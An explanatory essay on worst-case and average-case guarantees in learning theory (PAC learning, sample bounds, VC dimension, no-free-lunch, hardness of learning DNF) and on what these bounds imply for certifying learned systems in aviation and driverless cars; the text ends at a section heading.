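# Worst-case and average-case guarantees in learning theory, and what they mean for high-stakes systems

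## What a PAC guarantee promises, and what it averages over

Computational learning theory uses mathematics to study which rules a program can learn from labelled examples, how much data it needs and how long the computation takes. The field's best-known standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A program that meets the standard will, with high probability, produce a rule that makes few mistakes on new inputs.

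Guarantees about learning can be worst-case or average-case, and many are a mixture. A worst-case guarantee holds for every member of some set, for instance every possible input. An average-case guarantee holds on average, or with high probability, over cases drawn at random from a stated distribution. The difference matters most where a single mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine or aircraft control. A rule that is right 99 per cent of the time may be right on all the routine cases and wrong on the ones the system was built to catch. The PAC guarantee is worst-case in some respects and average-case in others, so it is easy to overestimate what it covers.

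### From a pharmacy counter to a definition

Suppose a pharmacy wants a program that flags prescriptions the pharmacist should ring the doctor about before handing over the drug. The pharmacist makes this judgement every day but has never written the rule down. The pharmacy does have old prescriptions, each with twenty yes/no facts (such as whether the patient is an adult, takes aspirin, or has a recent blood test on file) and a note of whether the pharmacist rang.

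*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) formalized situations like this, and later writers settled the vocabulary. The twenty facts about one prescription form an input, x. The pharmacist's unwritten rule is the target rule, c. The program has no access to c, but its designer assumes that c belongs to a known set of candidates, the concept class C. Here that might be all rules of the form "ring if this and this and not that". A probability distribution D, which nobody needs to know, describes how often each input turns up. The pile is the sample, which consists of m inputs drawn independently from D, each with the label that c gives it. The learner uses the sample to produce a hypothesis h, its own candidate rule. The average error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a new input drawn from D.

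A PAC guarantee uses two small numbers: ε, the average error the user will tolerate, and δ, the tolerable probability that learning fails altogether. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both. Finding an exactly correct rule might require seeing nearly every possible input to rule out rare corner cases, so the definition has to allow some error. A learner can also always receive an unrepresentative sample, so no learner can be certain of achieving even approximate correctness.

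An algorithm PAC-learns the class C if, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m such that:

- for every distribution D over inputs,
- and for every target rule c in C,
- with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m labelled examples from D,
- the hypothesis h has average error at most ε on inputs from D.

In symbols, for all D and all c in C:

Pr over samples S [ Pr over x from D [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

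Valiant's version had a single parameter in place of ε and δ, and it also forbade false positives. In the ε, δ definition, the sample size comes first, so one value of m must work for every distribution and target, including the hardest. The individual input comes last, inside the inner probability, so the definition limits only the proportion of inputs that are misclassified.

| Quantity | Treatment in the PAC guarantee |
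|---|---|
| Target rule c | Worst case over the concept class |
| Distribution D | Worst case over all distributions, but the same D in training and in use |
| Training sample | High probability: up to a fraction δ of samples may lead to a bad hypothesis |
| Single input x | Average under D: inputs with total probability ε may go wrong, whichever they are |

Valiant illustrates the last row with an urn that holds a great many marbles of S different types. Someone wants to draw a handful whose types account for at least 99 per cent of the marbles. Valiant proves that 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough to succeed with 99 per cent probability, whatever the proportions of the types. For ten types, that is about 2,920 draws. But the types still missing are likely to be the rare ones. A type that makes up one marble in a million will be missing from a handful of that size more than 99 times in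 100, and the bound still holds.

A PAC guarantee holds for every distribution D, but only if the training data and the later inputs come from the same D. It therefore doesn't protect against a changing world, though people sometimes read "for every distribution" that way. *PAC Learning* (Cashman, 2025) gives the example of spam filters. Spammers change their tactics, so a filter trained on old spam soon receives mail from a different distribution, and the theorem no longer applies. Cashman adds that the guarantee is also lost if the examples depend on one another or if the target rule is outside the assumed class. A mild change of distribution does limited damage, because the average error rises to at most kε if no input becomes more than k times as likely as before. No such k exists if the new distribution includes an input that never occurred under the old one.

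A PAC guarantee holds for every distribution D, which is more useful to someone who can choose the training data. If dangerous cases make up half of D, an average error of ε over D means an average error of at most 2ε on the dangerous cases. This requires a supply of dangerous cases to train on, and the 2ε bound is still an average over the dangerous cases.

### Why a few thousand examples are enough

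*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a short proof of the PAC guarantee for finite classes. Let H be a finite set of rules that contains the target, and let the learner return any rule in H that fits every example in the sample. At least one such rule exists, because the target fits.

Call a rule bad if its average error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore agrees on all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, and the probability that at least one of them fits the sample is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

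m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The argument assumes nothing about D or about which rule in H is the target, so the guarantee holds for every distribution and every target in H. The number of candidate rules affects the required sample size only through its logarithm, so even very large classes can be learned from relatively little data.

In the pharmacy example, let H be the class of AND-formulas over the twenty facts. An AND-formula is a list of literals, where a literal is a fact or its negation, and it outputs yes when every literal on the list is true. Each fact can appear unchanged, appear negated or be absent, so H contains 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 rules. The natural logarithm of that number is only 21.97. With ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.61, and the bound comes to 2,658 prescriptions, which is enough to find an adequate rule among the roughly 3.5 billion in H.

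There remains the task of finding a rule that fits. Valiant's paper contains a method for a broader family of formulas, of which AND-formulas are the simplest case. In Servedio's modern presentation it runs like this:

1. Start with the formula that contains all forty literals, each fact together with its negation.
2. Take each example with the label yes, and delete every literal that is false in it.
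3. Ignore the examples with the label no.
4. Output the literals that are left.

Suppose the pharmacist's real rule is to ring when the drug is a blood thinner, the patient takes aspirin and there is no recent blood test. These three literals are true in every yes-example, so the algorithm never deletes them. The hypothesis always contains all three, possibly with superfluous conditions, so it gives no false alarms. It also fits the yes-examples, because the algorithm deletes every literal that one of them contradicts. If the sample has no yes-examples, the output is the contradictory starting formula, which flags nothing. Counting that formula as one more rule leaves the figure of 2,658 unchanged. The algorithm makes at most 40 × 2,658 = 106,320 checks of a literal against an example.

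The amount of data needed has fallen since 1984 with little change to the method. Valiant's general theorem, applied to twenty facts at the same 1 per cent settings, requires about 321,000 positive examples.

Suppose that one prescription in 10,000 is for a child and meets all three of the pharmacist's conditions. The chance that none of these appears among the 2,658 examples is about 77 per cent. If none does, every yes-example concerns an adult, so the literal "the patient is an adult" stays in the program's rule and the program never flags a prescription for a child. This adds 0.0001 to the average error, a hundredth of what the guarantee permits. Because the definition counts all mistakes equally, the program can satisfy its PAC guarantee and still miss every child's prescription that it should flag, even though mistakes might matter most for children. If one mistake can cause a loss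 of up to L, the guarantee limits the expected loss only to εL, so a very large L calls for a very small ε.

Lowering ε requires many more additional examples than lowering δ. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 921 examples to the pharmacy's 2,658. Lowering ε by the same factor multiplies the total by 10,000, to 26.6 million.

### VC dimension and the unavoidable 1/ε

Counting the rules doesn't help when the class is infinite. Blumer and colleagues give the example of "medium build", which they define for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height this is a rectangle, and there are infinitely many rectangles. The class is still easy to learn. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples, and they show that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice under any distribution. With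 ε and δ both at 1 per cent, that is about 2,400 examples.

The important property of a class is how freely its rules can label a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible yes/no labelling of that set. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Rectangles with upright sides shatter four points placed like the points of a compass, but they shatter no set of five. Given any five points, four are enough to fix the sides of the smallest rectangle around them all. Any rectangle that contains those four must also contain the fifth, so no rectangle can leave out the fifth alone. The VC dimension of these rectangles is therefore four. Halfspaces, the rules that give yes when a weighted sum of n features exceeds a threshold, have VC dimension n + 1.

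Blumer and colleagues prove that, with no limit on computing time, a nontrivial class that meets a technical condition is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. If d is finite, any learner that returns a rule from the class that fits the sample needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

The same authors show that the factor 1/ε is unavoidable, using a distribution with only two inputs. Take two rules in the class that agree on input a and disagree on input b. Let b have probability just above ε, and let a have the rest. With probability about (1 − ε)^m, a sample of m examples contains only copies of a. The learner then has no evidence about b, and whichever label it chooses is wrong under one of the two rules. Pushing the chance of such a sample below δ takes about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples.

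Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove a second lower bound, based on the VC dimension d, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989). They take d inputs that the class shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. If the sample is too small, it is likely to miss half or more of these rare inputs. Because the class shatters the set, the labels in the sample carry no information about the labels of the missing inputs, and the learner can only guess them. The learner therefore needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, even if it has unlimited computing power and can use hypotheses of any form.

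In both proofs, all of the learner's difficulty comes from rare inputs. AND-formulas over twenty facts have a VC dimension of at least twenty, so with the error and failure probability both set at 1 per cent, the two lower bounds are 456 and 60 examples, compared with an upper bound of 2,658. No method that works for every distribution could therefore reduce the pharmacy's data requirement by more than a factor of six.

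For general classes, a gap of log(1/ε) between the upper and lower bounds remained for decades. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed it with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among many rules, each trained on a different but heavily overlapping part of the sample. The number of examples it needs matches the lower bounds up to a constant factor. The learner is improper, because a majority vote over rules in the class need not itself be in the class. Proper learners, which must output a rule from the class, cannot avoid the extra logarithm in general, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts.

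When D is unknown, no choice of ε protects every input, because D may give the critical input b a probability smaller than the ε the designer fixed in advance. If all 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of the twenty facts were known to be equally likely, any ε below one in 1,048,576 would allow no mistakes, but the finite-class bound would then require about 27.9 million examples, more than 26 times the number of possible inputs.

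### No free lunch

The finite-class bound assumes that the target belongs to a limited class. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can do without this assumption. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof that a computer has checked line by line. For any learning algorithm and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there are a distribution and a target rule for which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, produces a hypothesis with average error above 1/8.

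The proof averages over every possible labelling of 2m equally likely inputs. A sample of m examples covers at most half of these inputs. For any input v outside the sample, the labellings fall into pairs that are identical except at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives v the same label in both cases and is wrong in exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half of the uncovered inputs, which is at least a quarter of all 2m. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average, and a short calculation from its expected error of at least 1/4 gives the figures 1/7 and 1/8. The theorem is a worst-case statement about targets, proved by averaging over them.

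With twenty yes/no facts, the theorem applies to every sample of up to 524,287 examples. For any learner that assumes nothing, there is some rule on which half a million prescriptions may not be enough, whereas a learner restricted to AND-formulas needs 2,658. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the true rule is an AND-formula. If the pharmacist also rings about every patient over ninety, whatever the drug, that assumption is false and the calculation no longer applies. Agnostic learning drops the assumption and aims only to come close to the best rule in the class.

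### What "efficient" and "asymptotic" leave open

So far this section has considered only how much data a learner needs. According to Servedio, the novel feature of Valiant's model was that it made computing time equally central. Researchers call a learner efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in n, the number of features, and in 1/ε. The time may also grow with log(1/δ), but this rarely matters. The hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate, since otherwise a learner could put off all the work until someone used the hypothesis.

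A crude learner for AND-formulas could test every possible formula against the sample. With twenty facts, that takes about 9.3 trillion comparisons, which a machine performing a billion a second would finish in under three hours. With sixty facts, the same search would take nearly ten quadrillion years, while the deleting algorithm would need fewer than a million checks.

Servedio points out that learning a class can require far more computation than the number of examples would suggest. One such class contains all Boolean circuits whose size is at most some polynomial in n, which includes practically any rule that a computer of modest size could evaluate. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn this class, by the finite-class bound. But the only known general method is a brute-force search for a circuit that fits the examples, and for many classes there is good reason to think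 that no efficient method exists.

Requiring success under every distribution has a benefit here. Boosting runs the same learner several times on reweighted data, each time putting more weight on the inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong, and then combines the results. Because the learner must succeed under any distribution, it must succeed under the reweighted ones. Servedio reports that boosting reduces the dependence on 1/ε to a polynomial for every class that is learnable in the distribution-free sense. This does not hold for learners that need only handle the uniform distribution.

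All these statements are asymptotic, meaning that they describe how the resources needed grow as n increases without limit or as ε shrinks towards zero, ignoring constant factors. Hanneke's statement that a sample size is O(g) means that some constant times g is enough once ε and δ are small enough, but it doesn't give the constant. An asymptotic result therefore concerns an infinite family of problems, one for each n, whereas a system in use has one particular n.

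This limits what the owner of that system can learn from a result. A running time of n^10 is polynomial and 2^n is not, yet at n = 20 the first is about ten trillion steps and the second about one million. Even if a class provably has no efficient learner, a slow method may work well at the size someone needs, as the three-hour search did, and a provably efficient learner may still take too long to be useful. Explicit bounds, such as the one for finite classes, are more informative because they hold at any size and anyone can calculate them.

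### Hardness in the worst case and on average

Proofs that a class has no efficient learner use some definitions from complexity theory. P is the set of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the set of yes/no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a school can timetable its lessons without clashes is in NP, because a finished timetable is easy to check, though it may be very hard to find. RP includes all of P and is contained in NP. A problem is in RP if some polynomial-time algorithm that makes random choices never outputs yes when the answer is no, and outputs yes at least half the time when the answer is yes. RP matters in learning theory because learners work from random samples and may make random choices themselves. A problem is NP-hard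 if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

Most researchers believe that P and RP are both smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it. Hardness results for learning therefore depend on an unproven assumption. They show that if a class had an efficient learner, then a particular problem would have an efficient algorithm, so they are as credible as the belief that no such algorithm exists.

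The assumption can take a weaker or a stronger form. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, even if those instances are rare or contrived. A problem is hard on average, under a given distribution over instances, if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from it. Average-case hardness implies worst-case hardness, but the converse is not known to hold. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a cipher that resists attack for only one key in a million leaves almost every user exposed. They also need to choose the distribution carefully. Finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, since half of all whole numbers are even, but the product of two large random primes is believed to be hard to factor.

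Servedio sorts the known hardness results for learning by whether they rest on worst-case or average-case assumptions. Results that rest on worst-case assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, typically apply to learners that must write their hypothesis in a particular form. Results that apply to learners with hypotheses of any form rest on the stronger, average-case assumptions of cryptography. In both kinds of result, an "instance" is a whole learning task, with its data set and hidden target, not a single input to the learned rule. Average-case hardness therefore concerns how often learning fails across tasks, which is different from the average error ε of one hypothesis across inputs.

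## A flight system allowed one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets one of the strictest numerical safety targets in engineering. The most often quoted figure for airliners is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft carry a system that just meets the target and fly for 30 years, the chance of at least one such failure is about one in ten. An aircraft has many critical systems, so they do not think the target unreasonable.

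Suppose a designer wants to meet this requirement with a learned rule and a PAC guarantee. In the pharmacy example, the finite-class bound required 2,658 examples for an average error of 1 per cent. With ε = 10^−9 and δ still at 1 per cent, it requires (21.97 + 4.61)/10^−9, or about 2.7 × 10^10 labelled examples, even though the rule uses only twenty yes/no facts. A better learning algorithm would still need at least about 4.6 billion, according to the lower bound of Blumer and colleagues.

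Those figures allow one error in a billion inputs, whereas the aviation target is per hour. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a digital flight control system takes in about ten inputs a second or more. At ten a second, an hour contains 36,000 inputs, so ε has to fall to about 2.8 × 10^−14 and the bound rises to nearly 10^15 examples. Collecting them at that rate would take three million years of flying. The calculation is too strict in one respect, because it treats every wrong output as a catastrophe, and an aircraft can usually tolerate an isolated error. But a bound on average error doesn't distinguish harmless errors from deadly ones.

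### The rule of three

An engineer can also set learning theory aside, run the finished system and count the failures. The best possible result is none at all. If the system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The engineer rules out every p for which a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest p that survives satisfies

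(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, to two decimal places. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. It is also the finite-class bound for a class that contains a single rule, since ln|H| is then zero and ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Choosing among billions of rules makes the data requirement several times larger, but the requirement is large mainly because of the factor 1/ε, which applies even when no learning takes place.

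With hours in place of trials, showing that a system meets a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour takes 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. A system that only just met the target would probably fail the test, because it would average three failures in 3 × 10^9 hours. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be nearly 60 times better than the target.

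Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by calculating the average wait for the first failure in testing. Their target is a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^−9 per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they point out that such systems are so expensive that a tester can rarely afford more than ten.

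They do find an exception. A system that receives few inputs in service can tolerate a higher failure probability on each one, and testers may be able to feed it inputs much faster than it would meet them in use. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait depends on how often the system receives an input in service:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
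| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Flight control belongs in the top row. Butler and Finelli also think the lower rows are optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and somebody has to check each answer.

Littlewood and Strigini take a Bayesian approach, starting from a degree of belief and updating it on the evidence. If an observer has no prior opinion about the system and it has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next ten is therefore about 1 per cent. The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is only 50 per cent, so the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system a 50 per cent chance of surviving a billion more.

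### Evidence from outside the test

Nobody judges an aircraft by testing alone. Programmers also fix the faults they find, and the record of fixes might help predict later reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take another 340,000 years of running. (The match with the rule-of-three figure is a coincidence.) Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and it takes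 another long run without failure to be confident that it hasn't.

A manufacturer's track record is another source of confidence. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and every one has met its target. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next will also succeed as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will miss its target. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software.

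Redundancy looks more promising because it works well for hardware. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail in about 3 of every 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability is roughly 10^−8 per hour, and testers could check each version in a reasonable time. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

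Showing that the versions fail independently is as hard as the original problem. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure rate on the order of 10^−10 per hour. If the true rate were 10^−7, a thousand times higher, a century of testing would still most likely pass without a joint failure, and the testers might take this as confirmation of independence. Where failures are common enough to count, the evidence has contradicted independence. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would allow, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

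Versions can fail together even if the teams did not copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. A failure in one version suggests that the input is hard and that the others may fail too. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each version fails on a thousandth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a million. If two versions fail independently on the hard inputs, they fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 10^−9. This is a thousand times the 10^−12 that independence across all inputs would give. Neural networks trained on the same data set are likely to fail together too, since inputs that the data cover badly are hard for all of them.

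A later proposal by Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby avoids part of this difficulty. It pairs a complex channel with a second one simple enough that it may contain no faults. As *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, an assessor can then multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If these were 10^−4 and 10^−3, the product would be 10^−7. The assessor no longer has to show that the two channels fail independently, but must justify being 99.9 per cent sure that the simple channel's software is perfect.

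Proof can in principle cover every input, including those that no test would reach. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof may contain an error, in which case it gives no indication of how bad the system might be. They add that even a correct proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. In 1993 they thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none where it did so yet. Researchers have since proved properties of a small collision-avoidance network over whole ranges of inputs.

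Regulators have mostly responded by not requiring evidence that software meets such numbers. Britain's nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, did not allow an assessor to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms. In aviation, the 10^−9 requirement they quote excludes software faults, and the industry's software standard sets rules for careful development without stating a failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

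### What a small average error leaves out

Suppose a designer nevertheless has a sound bound, and the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This may be little comfort to someone worried about catastrophe, for four reasons.

The errors may all fall on one kind of input, as they did on children's prescriptions in the pharmacy example. In a region that makes up a fraction q of all inputs, the error rate can be as high as ε/q, or 100 per cent if q is no larger than ε. A landing system with an average error rate of one in 10,000 could fail every time it lands with a dead engine, if such landings make up no more than one in 10,000.

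Errors also differ in cost. To take account of this, replace the count of mistakes with a loss between 0 and some maximum L. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, concerns the mean of m independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The probability that this mean falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Dividing every loss by L brings it into the required range. Setting the probability equal to δ, solving for t and multiplying by L again shows that, for a fixed rule tested on new data, with probability at least 1 − δ,

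expected loss ≤ average loss in the sample + L × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

The margin grows in proportion to the maximum loss L, so keeping it constant requires a sample that grows with the square of L. With δ at 5 per cent and a maximum loss of 1, about 15,000 examples bring the margin down to 0.01. If the worst accident causes a loss a million times as large, the same margin takes 1.5 × 10^16 examples. If the sample contains no losses, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3L/m, which falls to 0.01 with 300 million examples. That is still 20,000 times the original 15,000, because the limit has to allow for the accident even though it never occurred in the data.

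A designer can give the worst mistakes more weight during training. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, did this for a program that watches a drone and predicts whether it is about to crash. Minimizing the overall error rate can produce a poor predictor even with unlimited data. If one flight in a thousand ends in a crash, a program that never raises the alarm is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The paper therefore derives separate bounds for missed crashes and false alarms, and lets the designer choose how much more a miss should count. These bounds still apply only to average error rates, taken over environments drawn from the same unknown distribution as the training environments.

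Small risks accumulate with use. If a system fails with probability p on each independent use, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million and n is a million, that chance is 63 per cent. A flight controller with ten inputs a second processes a million in about 28 hours. The chance is lower if failures tend to cluster, but clusters can be dangerous in another way, because software that smooths a network's outputs over time can hide a single bad output but may let through a long run of similar ones.

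Finally, the error rate can rise when conditions change. If no input becomes more than k times as likely, an average error rate of ε can rise to at most kε, the limit mentioned earlier. To see why, let P be the distribution that produced the data and Q the one the system meets in service. The error rate under Q is the sum of Q(x) over the inputs x that the rule gets wrong, and each Q(x) is at most k × P(x), so the sum is at most k times the error rate under P. The error rate reaches this limit when all the errors fall on inputs that have become k times as common. Suppose fog appears in one in a thousand of the landing approaches in the training data, and the aircraft then moves to an airport where it appears in one in five. Here k is 200, and an average error rate of one in 10,000 can rise to 2 per cent.

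### Neural networks and the aviation regulators

In 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autonomous flight software, began a joint project on how a regulator might approve neural networks (learned rules with very many adjustable numbers) for safety-critical use. EASA described the project's first report, published in 2020, as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", a development process for software whose behaviour comes from data. The process covers how developers manage the data, train the network and check the result, and it relies on generalization bounds to link performance in development to performance in service.

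A second project followed in 2020 and 2021, on a camera system that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, an updated version of its report, state the guarantee in this form:

average error over the operating conditions < error measured in development + a margin

The margin shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average over the whole range of conditions and can hide weak performance in some part of it, so they want developers to examine averages over smaller regions too. The guarantee also requires the development data and the images seen in flight to be independent samples from the same distribution. This is hard to check because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 dimensions, and a test for unfamiliar images can provide evidence but not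 a definite answer.

Some engineers would rather treat the network as untrusted and add a simple monitor that takes over when something goes wrong. Cima and colleagues doubt that this can work in general, because recognizing danger may be as complex as the network's own task, and an aircraft may have no safe action as simple as stopping a car. In their hazard analysis, the worst failures of a system that only advises a pilot rank as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. On a fully autonomous aircraft, an unnoticed loss of traffic alerts ranks as catastrophic if another aircraft is on a collision course.

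The public version of the report contains no failure rate per flight hour to set against 10^−9, and it omits the sections on tracking and full system integration as confidential. A rough calculation shows how far away such a figure would be. The theorem that Farid and colleagues use is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution over rules and adds a penalty for how far training moves that distribution from one fixed in advance. With N training environments, its margin is

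√((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where KL measures that movement. Even if KL were zero, 10,000 environments would leave a margin of about 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A margin of 10^−9 would take about 1.3 × 10^19 environments. Bounds for rules that make no errors on the sample shrink faster, in proportion to 1/N, but they only lead back to the tens of billions of examples with which this calculation began.

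Daedalean also studied a camera-based landing system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports eighteen approaches over two test flights in Florida. The system temporarily lost its guidance function during two approaches on the first flight. On the second flight, its guidance was slightly inaccurate because of errors in a runway database. Even with no failures, eighteen approaches would have been too few to support an upper limit below about 15 per cent on the failure probability per approach.

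Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of an approaching aircraft into 1,000 cells and found training data in about 700. The empty cells correspond to dangerous situations, such as being far off to one side when already very close to the runway, where collecting data is risky. An average over the data they had would give these situations almost no weight, yet the team rates undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic for a fully autonomous landing. They propose to fill the gaps with altered and simulated images, but these introduce a new difference between training and reality.

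EASA's rules have advanced more slowly than its research. The agency published a roadmap in February 2020, guidance for systems that assist a human in December 2021, and a second edition in March 2024 that also covers more autonomous "level 2" systems. These documents prepare for binding requirements. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI. Slides from EASA's research project on approving machine learning describe data completeness and representativeness as issues that often go unaddressed and have few tools designed for them.

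In an FAA-sponsored study from July 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning. They construct a different kind of argument, a safety case, for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assume the highest assurance level, the one for catastrophic failures. A developer has to argue that the system's specification captures what its users need, that the system meets the specification, and that nothing else in it causes unacceptable harm. The study, which is not FAA policy, treats measured accuracy as one piece of evidence among several.

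### Driverless cars and the miles they need

Road vehicles have a much easier target, because human drivers cause deaths far more often than airliner systems are allowed to. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. That is 11 million hours of driving, less than a two-hundredth of the hours needed for the aviation target.

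A commercial fleet can cover such distances. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. With no deaths, that distance would have put the upper limit on the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, still more than twice the human rate that RAND used. But Waymo's cars had already been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. Whether that death counts depends on the definition used, and counting it would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A second death would raise it to about 578 million.

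Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Over the same 127 million miles, Waymo reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is good evidence about injuries, but extending it to deaths assumes that the software avoids the rarest and worst crashes as well as it avoids the others, which an average over all crashes cannot establish. The rule of three also strictly applies to one version of the software in one set of conditions, and Waymo revises its software and moves into new cities as the miles add up.

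## Formulas that are NP-hard to learn

Even a class of simple-looking rules can need only a modest amount of data and still appear to take far too long to search.

Suppose the pharmacist has three reasons for ringing a doctor, each an AND of several facts, and rings if at least one reason applies. The target rule is then an OR of three AND-terms, called a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. With twenty facts, there are at most 3^60 of these formulas, or about 4 × 10^28. With ε and δ at 1 per cent, the finite-class bound requires 7,053 prescriptions, less than three times as many as for a single AND-formula.

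Finding a formula that fits is much harder. The deleting algorithm fails because a yes-example makes at least one of the three terms true but doesn't show which. Testing every formula at a billion per second would take more than a trillion years. A proper learner for this class must output an OR of three AND-terms. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) proves that no efficient proper learner exists unless RP = NP, and proves the same for two terms and for any larger fixed number.

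### Turning a colouring problem into examples

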